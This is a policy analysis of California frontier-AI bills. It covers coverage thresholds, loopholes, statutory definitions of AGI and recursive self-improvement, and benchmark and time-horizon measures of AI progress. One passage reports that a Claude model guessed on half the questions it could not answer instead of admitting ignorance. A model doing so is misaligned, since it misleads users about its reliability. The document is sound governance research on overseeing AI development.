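SB 53 places heavier duties on frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Companies already calculate their revenue, and counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid these duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

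Revenue is a poor guide to a developer's research, though. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the lighter duties. The revenue test is also slow, because it uses the previous calendar year's figure. A developer whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

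SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training run used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If the rental price of a chip fell from $2 an hour to $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million and the model would no longer be covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a state body would have set the compute threshold from 2027 onward, but the $100 million threshold would have stayed. Cheaper computing could therefore have removed models from the law's coverage even if the state had lowered the compute threshold.

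SB 27 uses research spending, which is closer to what a legislature wants to track. According to Lifland and colleagues, it defines a very large frontier developer as one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. The well-funded laboratory with no revenue would easily meet this test. Because the 12-month period is rolling, a fast-growing company comes under the law sooner than it would under a test based on the previous calendar year.

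A spending test is hard to apply when a developer owns its chips, because their yearly cost depends on the accounting method. Suppose a company uses 100,000 of its own chips for research. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a year's computing is worth about $1.75 billion. If the company bought the chips for $30,000 each and spreads that cost over five years, the yearly figure is $600 million, plus electricity. Depending on the company's staff costs, the choice of method could put it above or below the threshold for the same research. The statute should specify how to price chips that a developer owns, and should probably use the market rental price so that owners and renters are treated alike.

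### Moving research below the line

SB 27's spending test still depends on compute because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, it counts only research spending on models above 10^25 operations. If a company spends $1.2 billion on research, including $300 million on smaller models, only $900 million would count. The company would owe no monthly reports, and the cap on research computing would not apply to it.

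The larger problem is that companies may do their research with models the bill exempts. SB 27 would make very large developers wait after a frontier model's weights last changed before using it to automate frontier AI research. The bill doesn't yet set the length of this delay, and it exempts models under 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to do their research with smaller models. They think algorithmic progress is probably fast enough that a newly trained model below the threshold can already beat the older, larger models that the delay would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

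The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay and the pace of progress. If progress is g-fold a year, then after a delay of L months a new model at 10^25 operations matches an old one that took up to 10^25 × g^(L/12). With a six-month delay and sixfold yearly progress, that is about 2.4 × 10^25. The new model would therefore outperform an old one that took 2 × 10^25 operations, but not one that took 10^26. Matching the larger model after six months would require hundredfold progress a year.

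So the claim looks too strong if the best older models took 10^26 operations or more, at least at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. But a small model that a company designs only for research doesn't have to be good at everything, and distillation could improve it further. The rate may also be rising. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, even without much larger training runs. On balance, the loophole is serious, and it gets worse in the circumstances SB 27 is meant to address.

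Leaving out smaller models would damage the reports as well as the restrictions. SB 27's capability section covers only frontier models. If a company's engineers worked mainly with a smaller model, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the monthly reports could describe the company's larger models in full and omit the one doing the research. Employee surveys might show the effect on the research, but they wouldn't identify the model that caused it.

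Research can also move to another company. Lifland and colleagues note that startups could do AI research with a very large developer's models, without delay and without using up the developer's research allowance, and that the results might get back to the developer. The developer's reports would then show its research share falling while the research continued elsewhere. A drafter could require developers to include research that they pay for, supply with free or discounted computing, or have a right to use.

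### Capability tests and rules aimed at the company

A law could cover any model that reaches a set score on named tests, rather than relying on proxies such as training compute. A capability test doesn't become outdated as methods become more efficient, and it applies equally to cheap and expensive models. However, the developer learns the result only after training, and it is hard to establish how well such tests measure capability. McCandlish wants regulators to consider models' actual capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the size of a training run. A sensible way to combine compute and testing is to require tests from developers who use more than a set amount of compute, and more detailed reports from those whose models reach a set score.

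The legislature could also decide coverage by company instead of by model. A company might qualify based on its research spending, for example, and its reports would then cover general-purpose models of any size that it trains or uses in research. This would bring in the smaller Claude models and remove most of the benefit of moving research below 10^25. A company would also know its status for the whole year, without recalculating it every time it trains a model.

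The main drawback of requiring detailed reports on every model is that a large developer may have hundreds, including ones such as spam filters that the legislature doesn't need to read about every month. The statute could limit detailed reporting to the company's most capable models and any model that accounts for more than, say, 5% of the computing the company uses to run AI for its own researchers. The second condition is useful because it is harder for a company to disguise how it uses a model than how much computing went into training it.

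The baseline standards that the Governor of California recommended in November would apply to all AI companies. That helps with safety rules, because nobody has to guess at what point AI becomes dangerous. But it would be a poor choice for progress reports, since thousands of companies build products on other companies' models and have nothing to tell the legislature about frontier AI.

### Three difficult cases

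The rules give quite different results when applied to the following companies, all of them invented:

- A startup trains an efficient model with 8 × 10^24 operations. At sixfold yearly progress, it is as capable as a model that took 10^26 about 17 months earlier. The startup has $20 million in revenue and spends $150 million a year on research.
- A rich company has $50 billion in revenue and spends $2 billion a year on AI research, all of it on small specialized models. It has no frontier model, and its largest training run took 10^24 operations.
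- A foreign developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights for anyone to download. It has $200 million in revenue, spends $600 million on research and has no office in the United States.

| Rule, applied alone unless stated | Startup | Rich company | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No | No | No |
| More than 10^25 operations | No | No | Yes, on paper |
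| Revenue above $500 million | No | Yes | No |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | No | Yes | No |
| SB 27's spending and compute tests together | No | No | No |
| Capability test set at last year's frontier | Yes, after training | No | Yes, after training |
| All models of any company that meets SB 27's tests | No | No | No |
| All AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper |

The startup is the hardest to cover in advance because it is small by every measure except its model's capability, so only the capability test would cover it. Missing it for a few months may not matter much for following the frontier, since its model only equals one that another developer trained 17 months earlier. But the model is valuable evidence of how cheap that capability has become. The state could collect this evidence by asking anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^24 operations to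 file a one-page notice of the compute used and the scores on a few named tests. A training run of that size costs about $1.4 million on the earlier assumptions, so the notice should require very little work.

If one of the five largest developers had trained the same model, a rule covering all of a company's models would include it, even though a compute threshold would still miss it. The company-based rule therefore addresses the loophole well, but it does not cover a new competitor.

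Excluding the rich company loses little information, because it has nothing to report about the frontier. A revenue test alone would cover many companies like it. The company could use its money to start frontier development quickly, perhaps by renting 100,000 chips. SB 53 handles this fairly well, because the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, and its revenue would make it a large frontier developer on the same day.

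A law can cover the foreign developer and still fail to get a report from it. SB 53's definition refers to "a person" who has trained a frontier model, regardless of where that person is, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would cover the developer in principle. But however low the threshold is, a company with no office, staff or assets in the state can ignore a fine, and it may have no paying customers there to lose.

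The state can test the published model without this developer's cooperation. An agency can download the weights, run the same tests it requires of domestic companies and publish the scores beside theirs. But it can't find out how much computing the developer used, how its engineers work or what it has kept unreleased. A legislature could also require large cloud companies in California to report how much they run each open-weight model for their customers, which would at least show which foreign models people in the state depend on.

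## Defining "powerful AI" in a statute

A law that uses capability to decide who reports, or what they report, has to specify which capability matters. SB 53 mostly does not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes frontier models as the "largest and most powerful" AI systems, roughly equating size with power, and the statute itself measures only computing. A legislature that wants to follow progress toward powerful AI needs some idea of what powerful AI is. According to Newsweek, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argued that governments must define "the safe frontier" in law during 2027.

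Researchers can use a vague definition, but a statutory one needs to be precise because a state can fine a company for misapplying it. Two competent people who apply it to the same system should reach the same conclusion. A developer should be able to apply it in advance, and someone outside the company should be able to check the result. SB 53 already directs CDT to look for roughly these qualities. The definition should also distinguish between systems. If every chatbot meets it, or no system ever will, the legislature learns nothing from hearing whether a company has built a system that does.

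### Artificial general intelligence

People most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with first using the term in a 1997 paper. It has since become shorthand for several kinds of highly capable system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that AGI was the publicly stated target of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In his slides, he defined it as "human-level or beyond on all cognitive tasks". The word "all" would cause trouble in a statute, because a company could deny that it had built AGI by pointing to a single task that its model did badly.

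OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations. Suppose office work makes up 45% of a state's working hours and 60% of its wages. An AI that outperforms people at all office work but can't do physical work would be AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours.

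*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) raises another problem with the charter's wording. A system shows its economic value only once people use it, so legal or social obstacles could keep a very capable system from qualifying. A reporting law built on this definition could miss unreleased models, which the legislature knows least about.

According to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check most of this definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent.

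Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer several levels of AGI to a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one the 90th. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the top two levels as the 99th percentile, which Morris and colleagues now call "Exceptional", and "Superhuman", which means outperforming everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging and thought OpenAI's charter described something near Exceptional. Levels let a legislature track progress long before AI reaches the highest one, but Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. Until a statute or agency supplies one, reasonable people can disagree about what "most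 cognitive tasks" includes.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned AGI into a score. Under their definition, a system must equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each one 10 points. Graders test a system on narrower skills within each ability, using tasks adapted from tests for people, and a total of 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57:

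| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 |

This is much more precise than the charter, but the total depends on weighting every ability equally, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If the first three abilities in the table counted double, GPT-5 would score 86 points out of 130, or 66%. If working memory and the two kinds of long-term memory counted double instead, it would score 65, or 50%. GPT-5 could therefore meet or miss a legal milestone of 60% with the same test results, depending on the weights.

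Different graders can also give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this and suggest that readers judge whether a grader's assessment is reasonable. That works in a scientific debate, but a statute would have to name one grader or give detailed marking rules. A model could also easily fall short of a required score of 100%. One of the 100 points is for using a mouse quickly, with drawing circles as the sample task, so a model could earn the other 99 points and still not count as AGI.

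Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, propose testing a system on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people it outperforms on each, without combining the results into a total. They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, whereas Morris and colleagues compared them with adults who have the relevant skill. This difference matters because a model could beat 90% of high-school graduates at calculus and still do worse than most people who know calculus.

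They would also test the whole system, including its tools, because people will use it that way. The result then depends partly on what the developer builds around the model. A statute that says only "model" lets a company report the weaker result it gets without the tools. The larger obstacle for now is the lack of good tests for several of the faculties, so a state that adopted this definition today could not fully apply it.

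### One model, several verdicts

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At least one Claude model is less dependable at the simpler task of admitting when it doesn't know an answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5, set to maximum effort, guessed on half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

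The proof, though impressive, counts for little under most of these definitions. Few people earn a living by proving theorems, so it carries very little weight under OpenAI's charter. On the ladder from Morris and colleagues, it is evidence of superhuman performance in one narrow area, but the general rating still depends on most other tasks. It would add nothing to a score under the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. The guessing would lower the score, since their test of memory retrieval includes a model's tendency to make things up. Someone who thinks general intelligence means solving problems that defeated the best human minds would consider the proof strong evidence of it.

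*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes this kind of comparison more systematically. It uses five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so another assessor might disagree about particular cases. But the basic result is easy to believe because the definitions measure different things.

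Small changes in wording can also change forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which experts put the median arrival of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers at 2047, and that of full automation of labor at 2116. AI has advanced so much since the survey that the dates are of little use, but a 69-year gap between such similar descriptions should worry anyone who plans to put one of them in a statute.

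### Superintelligence and AI that replaces researchers

Superintelligence is a more distant milestone. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every area that matters, and Bengio's slides describe it as "superior to all humans". Nobody can test a model against every living person. Burnell and colleagues point out that even the best score in a sample is hard to use as a standard, because its uncertainty is difficult to measure. A high percentile is a more stable standard. Superintelligence is also a poor threshold for early warning, because a legislature that waits for it will hear about the most important changes after they have happened.

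Other definitions depend on whether AI can replace the people who build it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and create markedly more advanced systems without human input. They separately define "Replacement AI" as a system that does almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. An AI could take over research at its own company long before it could do physical jobs such as plumbing.

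For a legislature worried about a sudden acceleration in AI progress, Recursive AI is a better definition of powerful AI than AGI, because a developer can observe how its own research works without settling any argument about intelligence. The question is also pressing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the federal government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research. IFP, a think tank, takes their letter to mean that the companies are close to fully automating that research.

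The word "entire" makes the definition hard to apply. Two people would probably agree about a laboratory with no researchers left, but they might disagree about one where AI proposes and runs every experiment and a few people choose which results to pursue. The second laboratory could already be making very fast progress, so if the definition covers only laboratories with no researchers left, the warning would come too late. Outsiders also can't see how work is divided between people and AI unless the company provides records or access.

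*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) replaces words like "self-improving" with numerical tests. It would count a system as self-improving if its gain in capability per unit of resources stayed above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. The system would also have to keep auditable records of its changes and meet a condition on maintaining itself. Two assessors with the same records would probably agree on whether a system qualified. But this precision may not help much, because the test could cover unimportant systems. Any gain above zero is enough, so a program that got very slightly better at one minor task for a week might qualify.

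### Dangerous abilities and actual harm

A statute can name the abilities that worry legislators instead of referring to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" as a system that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as one that can carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure. They note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. This is a strong reason not to make AGI the trigger for a safety law, since a model that stores memories poorly may still be able to help someone build a weapon.

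These definitions are narrower, but they are not always easy to apply. The attack on Hugging Face looks sophisticated and probably had several stages. But a company that hosts AI models may not count as "critical infrastructure", so the agents might meet most of the definition but not the requirement about the target. With pathogens, evaluators can't safely ask a model to carry out the dangerous task, so they have to use safer tasks that resemble it and then argue about how much a good result proves. They may also have to keep the tests and results secret, which limits outside checking.

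SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm. The size of the harm is fairly clear, because people can count casualties and estimate property damage. The required likelihood is much less clear, because the statute requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no probability. Two assessors could agree that a model might cause a disaster and disagree about whether a chance of one in 1,000 is material. They have to apply the definition before any disaster has made the answer obvious.

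Harm is also a poor measure of progress. Suppose a developer trains a model that could help make a weapon, then adds safeguards that reliably prevent it from doing so. The catastrophic risk falls while the model's ability stays the same. A legislature that received only risk assessments might think AI had stopped advancing.

### What legislators have written

The federal bill S. 2604, introduced in July 2025, would require a government study of AGI. According to BillTrack50's *US S2604* (2025), the bill would have the Secretary of Defense set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee would analyze the trajectory of technologies that could lead to AGI, assess military uses and adversaries' abilities, and publish a report by 31 January 2027, possibly with a classified annex. In the summary, AGI covers systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across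 most cognitive tasks.

The word "potential" makes this definition even looser than the charter's, because someone could argue that today's models already have that potential. The looseness does little damage in S. 2604, because no company has to decide whether it has built AGI and the officials can explain in their report how they interpreted the term. A state legislature could give CDT a similar assignment. But the same words would be a bad basis for requiring developers to report, because a company's lawyers would choose the reading that required the least.

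In California's December bills, much more depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. AB 1 would count it as a catastrophic risk, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the bill would make developers assess their frontier models for such risks before internal use as well as before release. A developer would therefore have to judge whether a model could lead to recursive self-improvement before its own researchers started working with it. SB 27 would cap the share of computing used for recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that legislators also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which would require companies to know exactly which of their work is illegal.

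Short descriptions of AI that builds its successors differ on the most important point, which is how much humans can still be involved. Focal News describes AI systems that "build more capable successors", which could cover a model that writes some of the code for training the next one, as is already common. The Governor of California's description requires that no human take part, so a company with good lawyers may always be able to argue that its systems don't qualify.

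A drafter could first define the activity, perhaps as using AI to propose, run or interpret experiments meant to produce a more capable frontier model. The drafter could then set a threshold for human control, so that the definition applies once people review fewer than, say, one in ten of the decisions about which experiments to run. Developers would have to log those decisions, and the statute would have to define "review", since an engineer can approve a hundred proposals without reading them. Mowshowitz endorses AB 1 on the expectation that its technical issues will be fixed, but he also thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and if he is right, the drafters may not have long to fix the wording.

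The table gives a rough judgment of each approach.

| Definition | Would two people agree? | Can a developer apply it in advance? | Can outsiders check it? | Too easy or too hard to meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unlikely | Hardly | Partly, after release | Depends on "most" |
| "Competent" AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Only with an agreed set of tasks | After training | Yes, for released models | About right |
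| 100% on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues | Only with one grader or strict rules | After training | Yes, for released models | Perhaps too hard |
| AI research with no human input | Yes at the extreme, less so near it | Yes, from its own records | Only with access | Easy to avoid |
| A named dangerous ability | Depends on the test | After training | Partly | About right |
| Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | On the harm, but less on the risk | With difficulty | Mostly after the event | About right |
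| AGI in S. 2604 | Unlikely | Hardly | Partly | Perhaps already met |

### Naming no endpoint

A reporting law doesn't have to choose any of these. It can require the same set of indicators every month or quarter without defining powerful AI. SB 27's monthly computing figures, as White describes them, would work largely this way, because developers would not have to say how close they were to any milestone. A statute could also require test results for the most capable model a company used during the reporting period, whether or not the company had released it.

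This removes the hardest part of the legal test, deciding whether a system is AGI, and leaves only the question of whether someone measured it properly. A company can't avoid the requirement by arguing that its model falls just short of a definition. This approach also carries less First Amendment risk, since no company has to give an opinion on how close it is to AGI.

Two groups of researchers who have tried to define AGI support this approach. Morris and colleagues recommend focusing on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, since a system could score 90% without being able to store long-term memories. They recommend publishing the component scores alongside the total.

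An objection to requiring scores is that legislators won't know what the numbers mean. A committee member who reads that a score rose from 27 to 57 can't tell whether to hold a hearing. A busy member would at least notice a statement that the company has built AGI, and the legislature gains nothing by requiring a table of figures that its members ignore.

Comparisons with people solve part of this problem. A legislator doesn't need a theory of intelligence to understand a report that a model outperforms 95% of adults at reasoning and 20% at learning from experience. An agency can also write a short explanation of the figures, so that developers don't have to interpret them. The term AGI is less informative than it seems. Two companies could announce AGI in the same week under different definitions, with one model far more capable than the other, and the legislature would still have to look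 at the details.

The objection still has some force, because someone has to choose the indicators, and that choice reflects a view about what matters. A set of mathematics and coding tests would show fast progress but could miss a model that had become very good at persuasion. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone who adopts a standard should ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies and checks the results, and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition of AGI, and Google DeepMind's staff wrote both the ladder and the ten faculties. Their work may be sound, but a state that copied it without review would let companies set the standards by which it judges them.

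The statute should let a public body replace an indicator, but require it to explain the change and report the old and new figures together for at least a year, so that readers can tell whether a jump in the results comes from a change of test. The legislature will have to define recursive self-improvement or a dangerous ability if it wants to impose a cap or moratorium on it, but it can start collecting the figures before it settles those definitions.

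## Measuring what AI systems can do

A legislature that wants figures on AI progress can ask for a model's score on a single test, the length of the tasks it can complete, an index that combines many tests, or a measure of how well it predicts text. Developers and researchers already publish all four. The measures fail in different ways, and in late 2026 some show a sudden acceleration in progress while others do not.

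### Scores on a single test

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic fields, scored by the percentage a model answers correctly. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues described the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best result rose about ninefold in less than two years.

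Part of that rise comes from how the makers chose the questions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the makers removed candidate questions that the best models of the time could answer. Scores on a test built this way start low however capable the models are. Fable 5.2 also had tools, so its score isn't strictly comparable with scores achieved without them. Even so, a model that answers three-quarters of these questions is clearly far better at them than any model available in early 2025.

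Suppose a state had passed a law in 2025 that required developers to report their scores on this exam from January 2027, with 50% as a milestone. That milestone would have been six times the best score when the drafters chose it. The leading model would still have passed it before the first report was due, so most of the increase in scores would have happened before the legislature received any reports.

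Later reports would be less and less informative to the legislature. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. On the standard version of that curve, going from 8% to 74% takes about as much underlying improvement as going from 74% to 99%. If models improved by that much again over the next two years, the score would rise by only 25 points, and a committee might conclude that progress had slowed.

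Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This has already happened to MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. If a law had named MMLU in 2023, the required reports would have shown less than four points of progress in two years, and companies would have had to keep running the test after it had fallen out of use.

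The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. On a test of that length, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way. The larger difficulty for a statute is that 68% on the new test and 74.2% on the old one come from different models answering different questions, so nobody can combine them into one series. A company could also argue that a law naming Humanity's Last Exam doesn't cover HLE-Diamond.

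Naming a test in law also gives companies a reason to influence their scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model to track its performance. A developer can therefore anticipate the model's score and adjust the training before the state sees any results. It may want a high score for marketing, or a low one if a high score brings new duties.

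A single benchmark is the easiest indicator to explain and compute. A statute can safely rely on one if it lets an agency choose the test and requires at least one test on which the best model scores below, say, 50%. The agency would then have to find a harder test before the old one stopped being informative, without waiting for the legislature to notice the problem.

### How researchers calculate a time horizon

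A time horizon stays useful longer than a test score because it has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues developed the measure at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. They began by timing people on tasks. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a particular kind of file from four file names, took seconds. Making a program for testing financial trades run much faster took eight hours.

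METR paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and recorded how long they took. It set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person finished in two hours and another in eight, the task would count as four hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

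Models then attempted the same tasks about eight times each. The researchers gave each model software that let it run commands and see the results, and counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve for each model, which predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H ÷ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and H is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope, s, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of H and s that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

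If a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, its 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings, so the task must be about one-fifth as long as the 8-hour task.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
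|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same curve would give a 99% horizon of a little over two minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results. A statute that uses "time horizon" should therefore state the success rate, because the term alone could mean 8 hours or 1.6 hours for the same model.

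The name "time horizon" also misleads people. An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 8 hours, not to how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, so the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

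### What time horizons show now

In the original study, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and expected horizons to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Progress has been faster since then. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. The switch also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed (METR, 2026). METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Comparing figures published before and after the switch could therefore show progress that never happened.

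The larger set then also became too easy for the leading models. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated, which made it "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels". Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low.

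The range is so wide because testers need to see a model fail to locate the 50% point. If a model completes almost every task that takes a person up to 8 hours, its results fit a horizon of 15 hours nearly as well as one of 50. The estimate then depends on the few longer tasks, for which METR most often has to guess how long a person would take.

METR has been open about the limits of its measurements. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. When METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The title of its November update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

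That update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A legislature that saw only the coding results would overestimate how much skilled work AI can do. But ignoring those results would be equally wrong, since much of AI research consists of coding.

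### How far to trust a time horizon

The rate of growth is more reliable than any one model's horizon. If METR chooses tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratios between them change little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 8 hours could be anything from 3.5 to 18 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

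However, a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their curve is close to METR's above 30 minutes. The criticism therefore matters more for the historical trend than for current models, unless difficulty also levels off over some range of longer tasks.

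How a statute defines a "skilled person" could matter more. METR's testers had the skills for each task but had never seen the project before. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the software. A task that takes a newcomer "one month of skilled work", or 167 hours, might therefore take a maintainer 9 to 33 hours. A drafter should specify which kind of worker the milestone refers to, and the newcomer is the better choice because METR's published series uses newcomers.

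METR doesn't measure every model. After an update on 8 May 2026, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a result. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. A legislature's annual report could omit the latest model if it relied only on this small organization.

### Combining many tests into one index

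An index can continue after individual tests become saturated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, even though no model had taken every test. They assumed that each model has a capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The more its capability exceeds the difficulty, the closer its score gets to 100%.

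A simplified example shows how the method compares models that took different tests. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. By the formula, A is one unit above the easy test and one unit below the hard one, so the tests are two units apart. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above the hard test and two units above A. B is therefore three units above the easy test and would probably score about 95% on it.

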